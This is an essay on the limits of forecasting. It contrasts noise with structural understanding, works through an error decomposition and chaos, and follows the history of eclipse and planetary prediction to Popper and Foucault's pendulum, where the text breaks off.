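# Why Forecasts of Social Systems Fail Where Physical Forecasts Succeed: Noise and Structural Understanding

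## Two limits on a forecast

A forecast uses information available now to say what will happen later or how likely it is. Astronomers can predict the times of eclipses centuries ahead, and harbour authorities publish tide tables long in advance. Forecasts about people and their institutions have a much poorer record on the whole. Economists miss recessions, and publishers reject books that go on to sell millions. A common explanation is that physicists understand the systems they study and social scientists do not yet understand theirs. Another is that social outcomes depend on too many things that nobody can know in time, so even a perfect theory would forecast them badly. The first problem would call for better theory, and the second for better measurement, or humbler expectations where nobody can measure more.

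On 12 August 2026 the Moon's shadow passed over parts of Greenland, Iceland and Spain. Fred Espenak, NASA's eclipse specialist, had published the times more than twelve years earlier, in a table dated February 2014. *Path of the Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 Aug 12* puts greatest eclipse at 17:45:53.8 Universal Time, at a point off the west coast of Iceland where the shadow's track is 294 kilometres wide. Espenak had to estimate one quantity, the difference in 2026 between time measured by the Earth's slightly irregular rotation and time measured by uniform clocks, and he used 71.4 seconds. Measurements by IERS, the international service that monitors the Earth's rotation, imply about 69.2 seconds, so the table's times were roughly two seconds early.

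Weeks before the United States entered a recession in December 2007, most professional forecasters still expected growth for 2008. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Makridakis and Taleb (2009) contrast such events with sunrise and moonrise times, which a wristwatch can store up to the year 2099. They ask who predicted the credit crunch, the Asian financial crisis of the 1990s or the fall of the bank Lehman Brothers. The question is a little unfair, since some people did warn of trouble in housing, but financial crises are still harder to predict than sunrises.

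Some physical events are also hard to forecast. In Reykjavík, hundreds of people watched the eclipse through rain, and the Sun's disk was barely visible until totality, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Millions crowd Spanish cities to see country's first total solar eclipse* (2026). Many visitors had booked years in advance, relying on a prediction accurate to a few seconds, but nobody could have told them then whether the sky would be clear.

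### Structural understanding and noise

Structural understanding is a correct account of what determines an outcome and how, good enough to predict what happens when conditions change. Someone who believes that a barometer's needle causes rain lacks this understanding, but can still use the barometer to forecast rain fairly well for years. The error comes to light only when someone interferes with the needle, for example by holding it at "fair", and it rains anyway.

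Noise is anything that affects the outcome but is missing from the forecaster's information. It has four sources. The first is error in measuring the starting state, the condition of the system at the moment of the forecast. A driver whose fuel gauge reads a quarter full when the tank holds an eighth will misjudge how far the car can go. The second is unmeasured influences. A cook who follows the recipe exactly will still burn the cake if the oven runs twenty degrees hot and has no thermometer in it. The third is later shocks, such as a water main that bursts after a bus leaves on time and makes it forty minutes late. The fourth is chance, as in a coin toss.

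*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) notes that a die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic detail, and is random only to someone whose model omits that detail. Most everyday chance is therefore the effect of unmeasured, very small-scale influences. The exception is quantum randomness. According to standard theory, for example, no further detail exists that would determine when a radioactive atom decays.

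### Splitting the error

Statisticians can write the two limits as a sum of two terms. The version here follows *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024), which presents it alongside interviews with 40 families about how their children had fared.

Let Y be the outcome, X everything the forecaster knows about a case, and f(X) the forecast. Now collect all the cases that look identical to the forecaster, those with the same X. Their outcomes will differ, and they have some true average, m(X). If the aim is to keep squared error small, m(X) is the best forecast anyone could give for every member of the group, because nothing in the information distinguishes one member from another. Any actual miss then breaks into two pieces:

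Y − f(X) = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − f(X)]

The piece Y − m(X) is the distance between this case and its look-alikes. The piece m(X) − f(X) is the distance between the forecast and what it should have been. Squaring the sum produces both squares and a cross term, but the cross term averages to zero: within a group the forecast's error m(X) − f(X) is the same for everyone, while the deviations from the group's average cancel by definition. (This holds for new cases, ones the forecaster did not use in building the model.) What remains is

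expected squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − m(X))²]

where E means the average over cases and Var(Y | X) is the spread of outcomes among look-alikes. Lundberg and colleagues call the spread term irreducible error and the other one learning error. Irreducible error is what would remain if the forecaster made the best possible use of the information. Learning error is the extra that comes from using it with a wrong or badly estimated model.

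*Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) sets out the same split for yes-or-no events. If an event has a true probability r among cases that look alike, the irreducible part of the expected squared error is r(1 − r). Suppose exactly 30 per cent of flights like tonight's run late. A traveller who knows this and forecasts 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A traveller who doesn't know it and forecasts 0.5 adds a learning error of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04, for a total of 0.25. Knowing the exact risk would remove less than a fifth of the second traveller's error.

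Suppose an outcome has a variance of 100, and the available information can account for 20 of it. The irreducible error is then 80. The usual score for such a forecast is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecast accounts for. R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and always predicting the average scores 0. The predictive ceiling, the best score any method could reach with this information, is 1 − 80/100 = 0.20. A model with a learning error of 5 has a total error of 85 and scores 0.15.

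| Forecaster | Irreducible error | Learning error | Total | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the average | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary model | 80 | 5 | 85 | 0.15 |
| Perfect model, same information | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0.20 |
| More information, too few cases | 50 | 35 | 85 | 0.15 |

A team that spent years perfecting the ordinary model would gain 0.05. The bottom row shows why collecting more information about each case may not help either. Extra measurements lower the irreducible error and raise the ceiling to 0.50, but they also multiply the number of distinct groups whose averages the model has to learn. With the same number of cases, the added learning error can cancel the whole gain. Lundberg and colleagues make the general point that "more data" can mean more cases, which reduce learning error but not irreducible error, or more facts about each case, which reduce irreducible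 error but may well increase learning error.

### How irreducible is irreducible error?

The word "irreducible" is misleading, because the error is irreducible only for a particular outcome and a particular set of information, and it changes when the information does. If the cook gets an oven thermometer, part of the irreducible error in cake forecasts disappears. A better recipe would not have removed it. Physical forecasts have the same limit. *Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting* (2025) derives a minimum forecast error for turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids. That minimum stays above zero whenever the inputs lack some of the relevant information, however complex the model.

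More data does not always reduce learning error. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden fact about the system can take either of two values. No amount of the available kind of data shows which value is correct, but one observation under a different condition does. Similarly, a million more barometer readings from undisturbed houses would not refute our picnicker's belief, but holding the needle down once would.

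The decomposition assumes that the cases to be forecast resemble the cases the model learned from. When they do, a model can have almost no learning error without correctly describing how the system works. When the system changes, as in a structural break (economists' term for a lasting change in the relations or averages behind a model), the model's earlier score is a poor guide to its next forecast.

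### Why equal noise does unequal harm

Suppose we measure the starting states of two systems with an error of one unit each, and a forecast is useful until its error reaches 32 units. In the first system, the error grows by one unit every two days, much as a clock that runs slightly fast drifts from the true time, and reaches 32 units after 62 days. In the second, the error doubles every two days and reaches 32 units after ten days.

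Better instruments help the two forecasters very differently. Halve the measurement error, and with it the rate of the steady drift, and the useful life of the steady system's forecast goes from 62 days to 126. In the doubling system the same improvement buys exactly one more doubling, so ten days become twelve. The general rule for the doubling system is

useful life = doubling time × log₂(tolerance ÷ initial error)

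and the logarithm is what hurts. Twenty days would take a starting measurement 32 times better than the original, and thirty days one 1,024 times better. To match the 62 days that the steady system gave for nothing, the forecaster would have to measure about 67 million times more precisely.

In some systems, small errors in the starting state grow by a constant factor per unit of time until the forecast is useless. This behaviour is called chaos, and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made it famous. A forecast of the doubling system fails even if the forecaster knows the governing laws exactly, because the system amplifies small amounts of noise.

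In other systems, early errors shrink. Two cups of coffee, one poured at 80 degrees and one at 90, are both at room temperature by the evening, so misreading the thermometer in the morning doesn't affect the evening forecast. Noise can also cancel out in a total. With ten tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads is typically about 16 percentage points away from one half. With a million tosses, it is typically about a twentieth of a point away, although each toss is as unpredictable as before. The errors cancel because the tosses are independent. People imitate one another and react to the same news, so their errors add up instead. Makridakis and Taleb examined some 29,000 daily changes in the Dow Jones index of American share prices from 1900 to 2007. They counted 184 that were more than four standard deviations from the mean, where a bell curve would produce about two, and attributed the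 excess to human overreaction to good and bad news.

### Accuracy compared with what?

From January 1971 to May 2008 it rained in Amsterdam on almost exactly half of all days. Makridakis and Taleb found that simply forecasting the same weather as the day before would have been right 69 per cent of the time. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) cites a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70 per cent of the time, so always predicting that location would be right just as often. A rain forecast for Amsterdam with 70 per cent accuracy would therefore barely improve on a simple rule, whereas the same accuracy in predicting the daily direction of the stock market would be very profitable.

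Forecasters therefore speak of skill, meaning how much a forecast improves on a simple benchmark. The idea comes from meteorology, where the standard benchmarks are persistence (tomorrow will be like today) and climatology (tomorrow will be like the historical average for the date). R² compares a forecast with the average, which is a very weak benchmark. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used survey data on American children up to age nine to predict many outcomes, including height at fifteen. They searched through thousands of models per outcome, and the best procedure for height reached an R² of 0.62. A benchmark that used only the child's sex scored 0.33, so skill was 0.29. Adding the child's height percentile at nine raised the benchmark's score to 0.62, which reduced skill to zero.

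The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast still has skill. Users often set a stricter standard. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of farmers who need weather forecasts to be right 80 per cent of the time. If forecasts are that accurate only up to ten days ahead, monthly forecasts are useless for farming, even if they are slightly better than the historical average. The ten-day limit in the doubling example also depended on the chosen tolerance, and a user who could accept an error of 64 units would have had twelve days.

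### Two causes, one symptom

A benchmark shows how much a forecast improves on ignorance, and a ceiling shows how much further it could improve. Hofman and colleagues ask for both. If the ceiling on R² is 0.20, a model that scores 0.15 has little room left to improve. If the ceiling is 0.90, the same score means that 10% of the variance is irreducible error and 75% is learning error, so the modellers have badly misunderstood the system. The two forecasts would have the same total error, and an outsider could not tell from their misses which was which.

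The ceiling on accuracy is seldom known. Hofman and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, except in a few special cases, nobody had a way to calculate it for a complex social system. A low score alone does not establish it either. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses other explanations for poor results: the models may have been too limited, the training cases too few, or the measured facts uninformative or inaccurate. These have to be ruled out before concluding that an outcome is unpredictable, and testing many models on the same data does not rule out a problem with the measured facts.

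To separate noise from gaps in structural understanding, researchers need cases where one is absent, or where one can be varied while the other is held fixed. Foucault's pendulum turns at a rate set by the Earth's rotation and the latitude, whatever the details of its swing, so structural understanding is enough to predict that rate without a detailed starting state. Meteorologists know the laws of air and heat very well, so weather forecasts get worse over two weeks mostly because of noise. In economic policy the main limit is structural understanding, since relations that looked steady in the data broke down once governments began to rely on them. Experimenters can release the same songs into several separate markets and see whether the same ones become hits. A population's total births next year are much easier to predict than one couple's next child. Seismologists still disagree about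 which of the two limits earthquake forecasts.

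## Eclipses and planets

Babylonian astronomers were forecasting eclipses about two thousand years before Isaac Newton explained the motions that cause them. They kept dated records over many generations and noticed that lunar eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, a little over eighteen years. Astronomers call this period the saros. Espenak, in *Eclipses and the Saros*, traces this mistaken name to Edmond Halley, who took it in 1691 from a Byzantine dictionary that had misapplied a Babylonian word for 3,600 years.

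### A forecast from repetition

A solar eclipse happens when the Moon passes between the Earth and the Sun, which can only be at new moon. Most new moons bring no eclipse. The Moon's orbit tilts about five degrees from the plane of the Earth's orbit, so the shadow usually passes above or below the Earth. It lands only if the Moon is near a node, one of the two points where its path crosses that plane. The Moon's distance matters too, because a near Moon covers the whole Sun and a far one leaves a bright ring around the edge (an annular eclipse). For an eclipse to repeat closely, three cycles have to come round together. Espenak's figures show how nearly they do:

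| Cycle of the Moon | Length in days | Number in a saros | Total in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New moon to new moon | 29.530589 | 223 | 6,585.32 |
| Node to node | 27.212221 | 242 | 6,585.36 |
| Nearest point to nearest point | 27.554550 | 239 | 6,585.54 |

The first two totals differ by 52 minutes, and the third is about five hours longer than the first. So one saros after an eclipse, the Moon is again new, near the same node and at almost the same distance from Earth. The season is also nearly the same, because the saros is only eleven days longer than eighteen years.

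Using the rule requires none of this knowledge. Macmillan's *Predicting Solar Eclipses*, a textbook chapter, finds the period by trial and error. It is 223 lunar months of 29.53 days, which is about as long as 19 periods of 346.6 days, the time the Sun takes to return to the same node. Someone with a long enough list of eclipse dates could find the period without knowing what a node is. Greek craftsmen built the 223 months into a dial on the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze calculator from around the second century BCE, and its user forecast eclipses by turning a handle. Some recent AI weather models also forecast from past cases, without physical equations.

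The saros isn't a whole number of days, and the extra third of a day makes it harder to forecast where a solar eclipse will be visible. During those eight hours the Earth turns through about 120 degrees, so the next solar eclipse in a series falls roughly a third of the way round the world to the west. The track returns to about the same region only after three saroses, or 54 years and 34 days. This matters less for lunar eclipses, because everyone on the night side of the Earth can see them.

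The eclipse of 12 August 2026 is a fair test of the rule. The previous eclipse in its series, on 1 August 2008, was greatest at 10:21 Universal Time, over northern Russia. Adding 6,585 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes gives 18:04 on 12 August 2026. The greatest eclipse actually came at about 17:46. The rule contains no physics and was applied to a single earlier date, yet it was only 18 minutes out after eighteen years. It could not, however, have predicted that Iceland would be a good place to see the eclipse.

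The rule also eventually stops working for each series of eclipses, which can't be predicted from repetition alone but can be predicted from knowing how the nodes work. The Moon's 242 returns to the node take 52 minutes longer than 223 lunar months, and the Moon covers about half a degree in that time. Each eclipse in a series therefore shifts by about half a degree relative to the node. Eclipses are possible up to about 18 degrees on either side, and 36 degrees in steps of half a degree makes about 72 eclipses. NASA's *Eclipses During 2026* lists the August eclipse as number 48 of 72. Its series began in 1179 and will end in 2459, and adding 6,585 days to the date of the last eclipse will not give the date of another.

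### Ptolemy's useful circles

Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century CE, went beyond repeating cycles and built a geometric model of the planets' motion. The Earth stands still, and each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle. The Earth sits slightly away from the larger circle's centre. The equant is a point the same distance from that centre on the opposite side. The epicycle's centre moves at a steady angular speed as seen from the equant, but its speed varies as seen from the Earth.

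No planet moves like this, but the tables that Ptolemy's successors computed from the scheme stayed in use for more than 1,300 years and usually put a planet within a degree or two of its true place. They worked because the scheme imitated the effects of real motions. For an outer planet such as Mars, the epicycle stands in for the Earth's yearly motion around the Sun, which makes Mars appear to loop backwards from time to time. The equant closely imitates the way a planet speeds up when it is nearer the Sun.

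The error showed up on questions that Ptolemy had not fitted his geometry to answer. To get the Moon's direction right, he placed it almost twice as close to the Earth at some half moons as at some full moons. It should then have looked nearly twice as wide, but anyone can see that it doesn't. Venus was a harder case because nobody could check it by eye. Ptolemy's arrangement always keeps Venus between the Earth and the Sun, so it can never appear fully lit. In 1610 Galileo observed Venus through a telescope and saw it go through a full set of phases, like the Moon. This is the same mistake the barometer believer made in the previous section, but it was much harder to spot because Ptolemy's scheme forecast well on the questions it was built to answer.

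### What gravity added

Newton's theory of gravitation, published in 1687, let astronomers calculate the positions of the Sun and Moon, and so where the Moon's shadow would fall. According to Cosmos' *The eclipse that proved a coup for Newtonian theory*, the eclipse of 3 May 1715 was the first predicted from the theory. Halley mapped the shadow's path across England and Wales beforehand and wrote to country clergymen and other likely observers to ask what they saw.

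Dozens of reports came back. Steel (2001), in *Eclipse*, explains why a wide scatter of untrained witnesses was worth more than a lot of measurements from one observatory. If a curate in a churchyard saw a moment of totality and a verger a mile to the east did not, the edge of the shadow had passed between them. By such means Halley fixed the limits of the path to within a mile or so and could mark his own forecast. The northern limit was 3 miles out and the southern one 20. The path was 183 miles wide, 23 more than Halley had drawn, because nobody in 1715 knew the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon well enough. Fine Books & Collections' *Chasing the Moon's Shadow* puts the correction on Halley's second map at eighteen miles to the south and four minutes in the times. Four minutes sounds like a lot, but it corresponds to the Moon being about two arcminutes from its calculated place,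 a fifteenth of its own width. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and an arcsecond a sixtieth of that.)

Gravity's role in this is less clear than the story suggests. Astronomers had been drawing eclipse maps since the seventeenth century, and the historian Rebekah Higgitt, in an article reposted by Portside, points out that Halley was not the only one to predict the 1715 eclipse accurately. The advantage of Newton's theory grew over the following two centuries. The Moon's motion has many small irregularities, and the law of gravity let astronomers work out each one from its cause, such as the pull of the Sun or Venus, instead of waiting for enough eclipses to reveal it.

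### The eclipse of 12 August 2026

Aluas, Fodor and Minută (2026), in *Short-term solar eclipse predictions using Euclidean geometry and dynamical systems*, tested how well Newton's laws alone predict eclipses. They took the positions and velocities of the Sun, Earth and Moon at midnight on 1 January 2026 from a NASA service, simulated the three bodies' motion under their mutual gravity, and checked minute by minute whether the Moon's shadow touched the Earth. Computing the orbits took a few hundredths of a second. For the annular eclipse of 17 February, the calculation matched NASA's times to within a minute. For the August eclipse, it was 11 to 13 minutes early, hardly better than the saros. They attribute the errors to leaving out the other planets and general relativity, and to approximations in the arithmetic.

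After one year, the calculation put the Earth about 95,000 kilometres from its true position, and after ten years, 3.8 million. The one-year error would have ruined an eclipse forecast if the Sun had not been off by nearly the same distance in the same direction. Most of the error cancels because an eclipse depends only on the relative positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. The Earth's error also grew far more slowly than a chaotic error would, roughly quadrupling between the first year and the second but only doubling between the fifth and the tenth.

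Professional forecasts include what the bare calculation omits. Quaglia, Irwin and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of the Eclipse Solar Radius by Flash Spectrum Video Analysis*, list the inputs and how well astronomers know each. For the recent past, calculated distances to the Moon agree with laser measurements to well under a metre. Satellites have mapped the Moon's mountains to better than ten metres, and astronomers measure the Earth's rotation to well under a thousandth of a second. They suggest that, with these inputs, forecasts of the start and end of totality should be accurate to about a tenth of a second for eclipses near the present day.

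The weakest input was the size of the Sun. Since 1891, published forecasts had used an apparent radius of 959.63 arcseconds at the Earth's average distance. To check this value, Quaglia and colleagues filmed the August 2017 eclipse near Vale, Oregon, just inside the southern edge of the path, where small errors in the radius most affect the predicted length of totality. Raising the radius from 959.63 to 960.00 arcseconds shortens totality by 1.8 seconds on the central line and by 19.3 seconds at Vale. Their film gave a radius of 959.95 arcseconds, about a third of an arcsecond more than the standard value.

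Carter reports in *Most solar eclipse maps have a major flaw* that the old radius misplaces the edge of the 2026 eclipse path by up to 600 metres, and that ignoring the Moon's mountains can misplace it by up to 5 kilometres, enough to affect whether some suburbs of Madrid and Bilbao saw totality.

For everyone else, the main uncertainty came from the Earth's rotation, the one quantity Espenak had to estimate, and no longer from the orbits. A second forecast from NASA agrees with Espenak's to about a second on the moment of greatest eclipse, measured on the uniform time scale that astronomers use for orbits, but its estimate for the rotation is four seconds higher.

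### Small misses and wrong theories

Astronomy's low noise does more than make for good forecasts. It also lets astronomers see when a theory is slightly wrong.

Around 1600 Johannes Kepler was trying to fit an orbit to Mars. His system had the Sun at its centre, but the orbit was still a circle with an equant, Ptolemy's device. The best version missed the observed positions by up to eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's width. Ptolemy could not have noticed an error that small, because his observations were accurate only to about ten arcminutes. Kepler had the measurements of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, which were accurate to about two. The error was too large to blame on Brahe's measurements, so Kepler abandoned the circle and eventually arrived at the ellipse.

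By the 1840s Uranus, which William Herschel had discovered in 1781, was about two arcminutes from where Newton's theory put it, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France separately assumed that the theory was right and calculated where an unseen planet could be to cause the discrepancy. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle pointed the Berlin observatory's telescope at Le Verrier's position and found Neptune within a degree of it. Adams's position was less accurate. Both men had given Neptune much too large an orbit, so their forecasts were good enough to show where to look in 1846 but would have been badly wrong within decades.

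In the previous section's terms, Neptune had been noise, an unmeasured influence on a system that astronomers otherwise understood. Discovering it reduced the error in forecasts of Uranus without changing the theory.

The philosopher Karl Popper liked to cite the discovery of Neptune as a critical test that Newton's theory could have failed but passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* contrasts this with the reply of Popper's former student Imre Lakatos. Lakatos thought that if Galle had found nothing, nobody would have given up Newton's theory, and astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet.

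Something close to Lakatos's imaginary case happened with Mercury. Seen from the Earth, the point where Mercury comes nearest the Sun shifts by about 5,600 arcseconds a century. About 5,025 of these come from the slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which moves the frame astronomers measure from, and about 530 come from the pull of the other planets. That leaves about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a fortieth of the Moon's width. Le Verrier found this excess in 1859, first estimated at 38 arcseconds, using records of when Mercury had crossed the face of the Sun since 1697. It was far too large to be an error in the timings.

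Le Verrier tried what had worked before and proposed an unseen planet, or a group of small ones, inside Mercury's orbit. A French country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and the proposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, often during total eclipses, when the sky near the Sun goes dark. Two Americans reported strange objects during the 1878 eclipse, but nobody could confirm the sightings. Astronomers kept Newton's theory throughout, much as Lakatos would have expected.

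Albert Einstein accounted for the excess in November 1915. In general relativity an orbit's nearest point advances on each lap by an angle of

6πGM ÷ [c²a(1 − e²)]

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius (strictly, half its long axis) and e its eccentricity, a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds a lap. Mercury makes 415 laps a century, and the product is 43. Einstein had no number left to adjust. Vulcan had needed a mass and an orbit chosen to fit, and it still wasn't there.

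So Uranus and Mercury showed the same symptom, a small steady drift from the forecast. With Uranus the fault was in the information and with Mercury it was in the theory, and the size of the drift gave no clue which. Telescopes settled the matter. But astronomers could only start looking because the drift stood out from the noise, and a little arithmetic shows how unusual that is. Suppose a theory is wrong by an amount d, and each observation carries random noise of typical size s. Averaging n independent observations reduces the noise to s ÷ √n, and the fault begins to stand out when it is about twice that, which takes

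n ≈ (2s ÷ d)²

observations. If the noise is a tenth of the fault, a single observation will do. If the noise is a hundred times the fault, it takes about 40,000. An economist with one figure per quarter would need 10,000 years of data, during which the economy would have to keep working in the same way. A fault that small would do little harm to any one forecast. The trouble is that larger ones can hide too: a fault a tenth as big as the noise still takes 400 quarters, or a century, to show. Several rival theories can therefore survive side by side in a noisy subject, and their survival says little about how good any of them is.

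### How far ahead

When astronomers calculate eclipses centuries away, the location is the first thing they get wrong. Halley was the first to notice, from the times of ancient eclipses, that the days are getting longer. Tides steadily slow the Earth's spin, and winds and movements in the liquid core alter it irregularly. The steady slowing adds up over the centuries. Astronomers in Babylon recorded a total eclipse on 15 April 136 BCE, and a calculation that treats every day since then as being as long as today puts its track about 49 degrees of longitude too far west. Astronomers can correct for this in the past using records like the Babylonian one, though the records can be hard to interpret. *Analyses on Christoph Clavius' Reports of Total Solar Eclipses* (2026) re-examines what the Jesuit astronomer Clavius saw from Rome in 1567, a "slender circle" of light around the whole Moon. Scholars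 have disagreed over whether that eclipse was total, annular or something in between.

A forecaster can extrapolate the slowing of the Earth's rotation, but nobody knows how the core will affect it in 2700. Each minute of error in the predicted rotation shifts an eclipse's track by a quarter of a degree of longitude, or 28 kilometres at the equator. The date and time of an eclipse several centuries away can therefore be close to certain on the uniform time scale, while its track may be a few hundred kilometres from its mapped position.

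Forecasts of the planets' own orbits last much longer, but the orbits too are chaotic. In 1989 the French astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the inner planets' positions grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, roughly every five million years. In the doubling formula from the previous section, that is a doubling time of about three million years. In Laskar's example, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to only about 150 metres after ten million years. After a hundred million it reaches 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so we cannot predict where on its orbit the Earth will be.

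More recent work has shortened the horizon. In 2011 Laskar and colleagues included the large asteroids Ceres and Vesta, whose close encounters with each other are chaotic, and found that nobody could reconstruct the changing shape of the Earth's orbit more than about 60 million years back, however good the measurements of the planets. In 2024 Nathan Kaib and Sean Raymond added passing stars, which tug on the giant planets, and found that this shortened the limit by another five to seven million years. The limit matters to geologists because they use the orbit's past to date ancient climates.

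The general layout of the planets' orbits can be predicted much further ahead than the planets' positions. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau computed 2,501 possible futures for the solar system over five billion years, starting Mercury's orbit in places less than a metre apart. In about one per cent of them, Mercury's orbit stretched enough to risk a collision with Venus or the Sun. In the rest, the orbits stayed roughly as they are now. Federico Mogavero, Nam Hoang and Laskar partly explained this stability in 2023. They found that some combinations of the inner planets' motions are about a hundred times less chaotic than others and keep the orbits within bounds long after individual positions have become unpredictable.

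### Popper on eclipses and revolutions

Popper thought the success of eclipse forecasts had misled people about history. He was criticizing historicism, his term for the belief that history moves by its own laws towards a fixed end, and that social science should discover those laws and predict the end. His main example was Marx. Historicists reasoned that if astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, a mature science of society should be able to predict a revolution.

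The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that scientific laws yield conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". An eclipse forecast is unconditional, but astronomers derive it from conditional predictions plus statements that the conditions hold. These statements give the positions and motions of the Sun, Moon and Earth and assume that nothing else will interfere. Over long periods, that assumption is safe only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Popper held that such systems are very rare in nature and that modern society isn't one of them. Being able to forecast eclipses is therefore no reason to expect that anyone can forecast revolutions.

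Eclipse forecasts succeed largely because the orbits are nearly isolated from outside influences. Even when Aluas and colleagues left out the other planets' pull, their result was only minutes off after seven months, because the neglected pulls are weak or act almost equally on the bodies involved. Forecasts fail where this isolation breaks down. Winds, tides and the core alter the Earth's spin, and the resulting uncertainty limits maps of eclipses distant in time long before uncertainty in the orbits does.

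But the three conditions are matters of degree, and the solar system doesn't fully meet any of them. Other stars pass by it. The Moon moves away from the Earth by nearly four centimetres a year, so in some hundreds of millions of years it will look too small to cover the Sun and total eclipses will stop. Whether a forecast can succeed depends on how much the system changes within the time the forecast covers. Popper's conditions rule out forecasting a society's distant future, but they don't rule out forecasting next year's total of births.

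Recurrence seems to matter less than Popper thought, at least once there is a good theory. Predictions from the saros depend on it entirely, but Le Verrier made his calculation before Uranus had completed one orbit since its discovery. Repetition can substitute for structural understanding or help forecasters find it, but those who already have that understanding can manage without repetition. Every eclipse is unique, with its own track and duration, so the uniqueness of historical events, which Popper stresses in the same argument, does not by itself prevent forecasting. Revolutions are hard to forecast because nobody knows which of their features would have to recur.

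Popper also argued that the course of history depends partly on what people will discover, and that nobody can predict a discovery without already having made it. The motion of the planets doesn't depend on what people discover, and publishing the date of an eclipse doesn't affect the Moon.

*Revisiting Popper*, an essay on the blog Understanding Society, adds a case from astronomy, a distant star surrounded by debris that is still forming into planets. Physicists know the forces at work there but can't predict even roughly how the system will turn out. The essay attributes this to the number of bodies, because nobody can solve the equations for many bodies exactly. As a reader replied, though, computers can simulate such systems without an exact solution, and astronomers do this for our own planets every day. The difficulty is that countless lumps of rock keep colliding and deflecting one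 another, so tiny errors in the starting state grow quickly. Our solar system went through the same stage about 4.5 billion years ago. An astronomer who knew the laws perfectly could not have forecast then that Earth would form, let alone a Moon of just the right size to cover the Sun.

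## Foucault's pendulum

An eclipse forecast starts from the positions and speeds of the Sun, Moon and Earth. In 1851 the French physicist Léon Foucault made a prediction about a pendulum that required neither its position nor its speed. He tried the experiment in January with a two-metre wire in a cellar, then with an eleven-metre wire at the Paris Observatory. In March he hung a 28-kilogram ball, a brass shell filled with lead, on a 67-metre wire from the dome of the Panthéon in Paris. That April, The Spectator described the round table beneath it, which was about twenty feet across and marked in degrees. On each return, the ball reached a point about 2.3 millimetres to one side of the last, and a stylus on the ball cut a mark in a pile of sand. The line of the swing turned clockwise by about 11 degrees an hour.

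Nothing was pushing the ball sideways, so the floor had to be turning underneath it. Scientists had long accepted the Earth's rotation because of the daily motion of the stars and the flattening of the globe at the poles, but now anyone could watch it in a closed room.

### Two centuries of near misses

Earlier physicists had looked for the Earth's rotation mostly by dropping objects. The top of a mine shaft moves east slightly faster than the bottom, so a falling ball should land a little to the east. Sommeria (2017), in *Foucault and the rotation of the Earth*, describes the best-known attempt, by Ferdinand Reich in a 158-metre shaft in Saxony. Reich's 106 drops landed on average 2.8 centimetres to the east, as theory predicted, but they scattered by more than that, and Sommeria finds the result not fully convincing. Averaging 106 drops should reduce the effect of the scatter about tenfold,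 enough for the 2.8 centimetres to stand out, but no number of drops would average out a steady draught or a release that always nudged the ball the same way.

Members of a scientific society in Florence had seen the effect in the 1660s, when Vincenzo Viviani, a pupil of Galileo, noted that their pendulum veered. They treated this evidence of the Earth's rotation as noise, and later stopped the veering by hanging the weight from two cords instead of one. In 1837 the mathematician Denis Poisson concluded, too hastily, that the Earth's rotation would affect a pendulum too weakly to notice. The effect is very weak in any one swing, but the Panthéon pendulum swung about 220 times an hour, and the small displacements all went the same way.

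### Where the sine comes from

*Rotation of the swing plane of Foucault's pendulum and Thomas spin precession* (2008) points out that 11 degrees an hour matches neither of the obvious guesses. The line of the swing would not turn at all on a motionless Earth, and it would turn by 15 degrees an hour if it lagged behind the whole of the Earth's rotation.

Foucault got the idea from a flexible steel rod he had fixed in a lathe. He set the rod vibrating, turned the lathe by hand, and saw that the rod kept vibrating in the same direction. Basano (2018), in *The Foucault Pendulum Precession and the Additivity of Infinitesimal Rotations*, suggests a kitchen version using a plumb line hung through a hole in the bottom of an empty tomato can. If someone sets the line swinging and rolls the upright can between their palms, the weight keeps swinging along the same line above the floor. To an ant riding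 on the can, that line would seem to turn in the opposite direction to the can.

Basano offers this partly as an answer to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who told the *New York Times* in 1993 that he had never understood museum pendulums. Gould reasoned that because the building turns with the Earth, the swing should turn with the building. But twisting the support doesn't push the weight sideways.

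At the North Pole, the ceiling holding the pendulum turns with the Earth, while the pendulum keeps swinging in the same plane relative to the stars. The Earth makes one full turn relative to the stars in a sidereal day, which is 23 hours and 56 minutes. In that time, the line of the swing appears to make one full turn clockwise.

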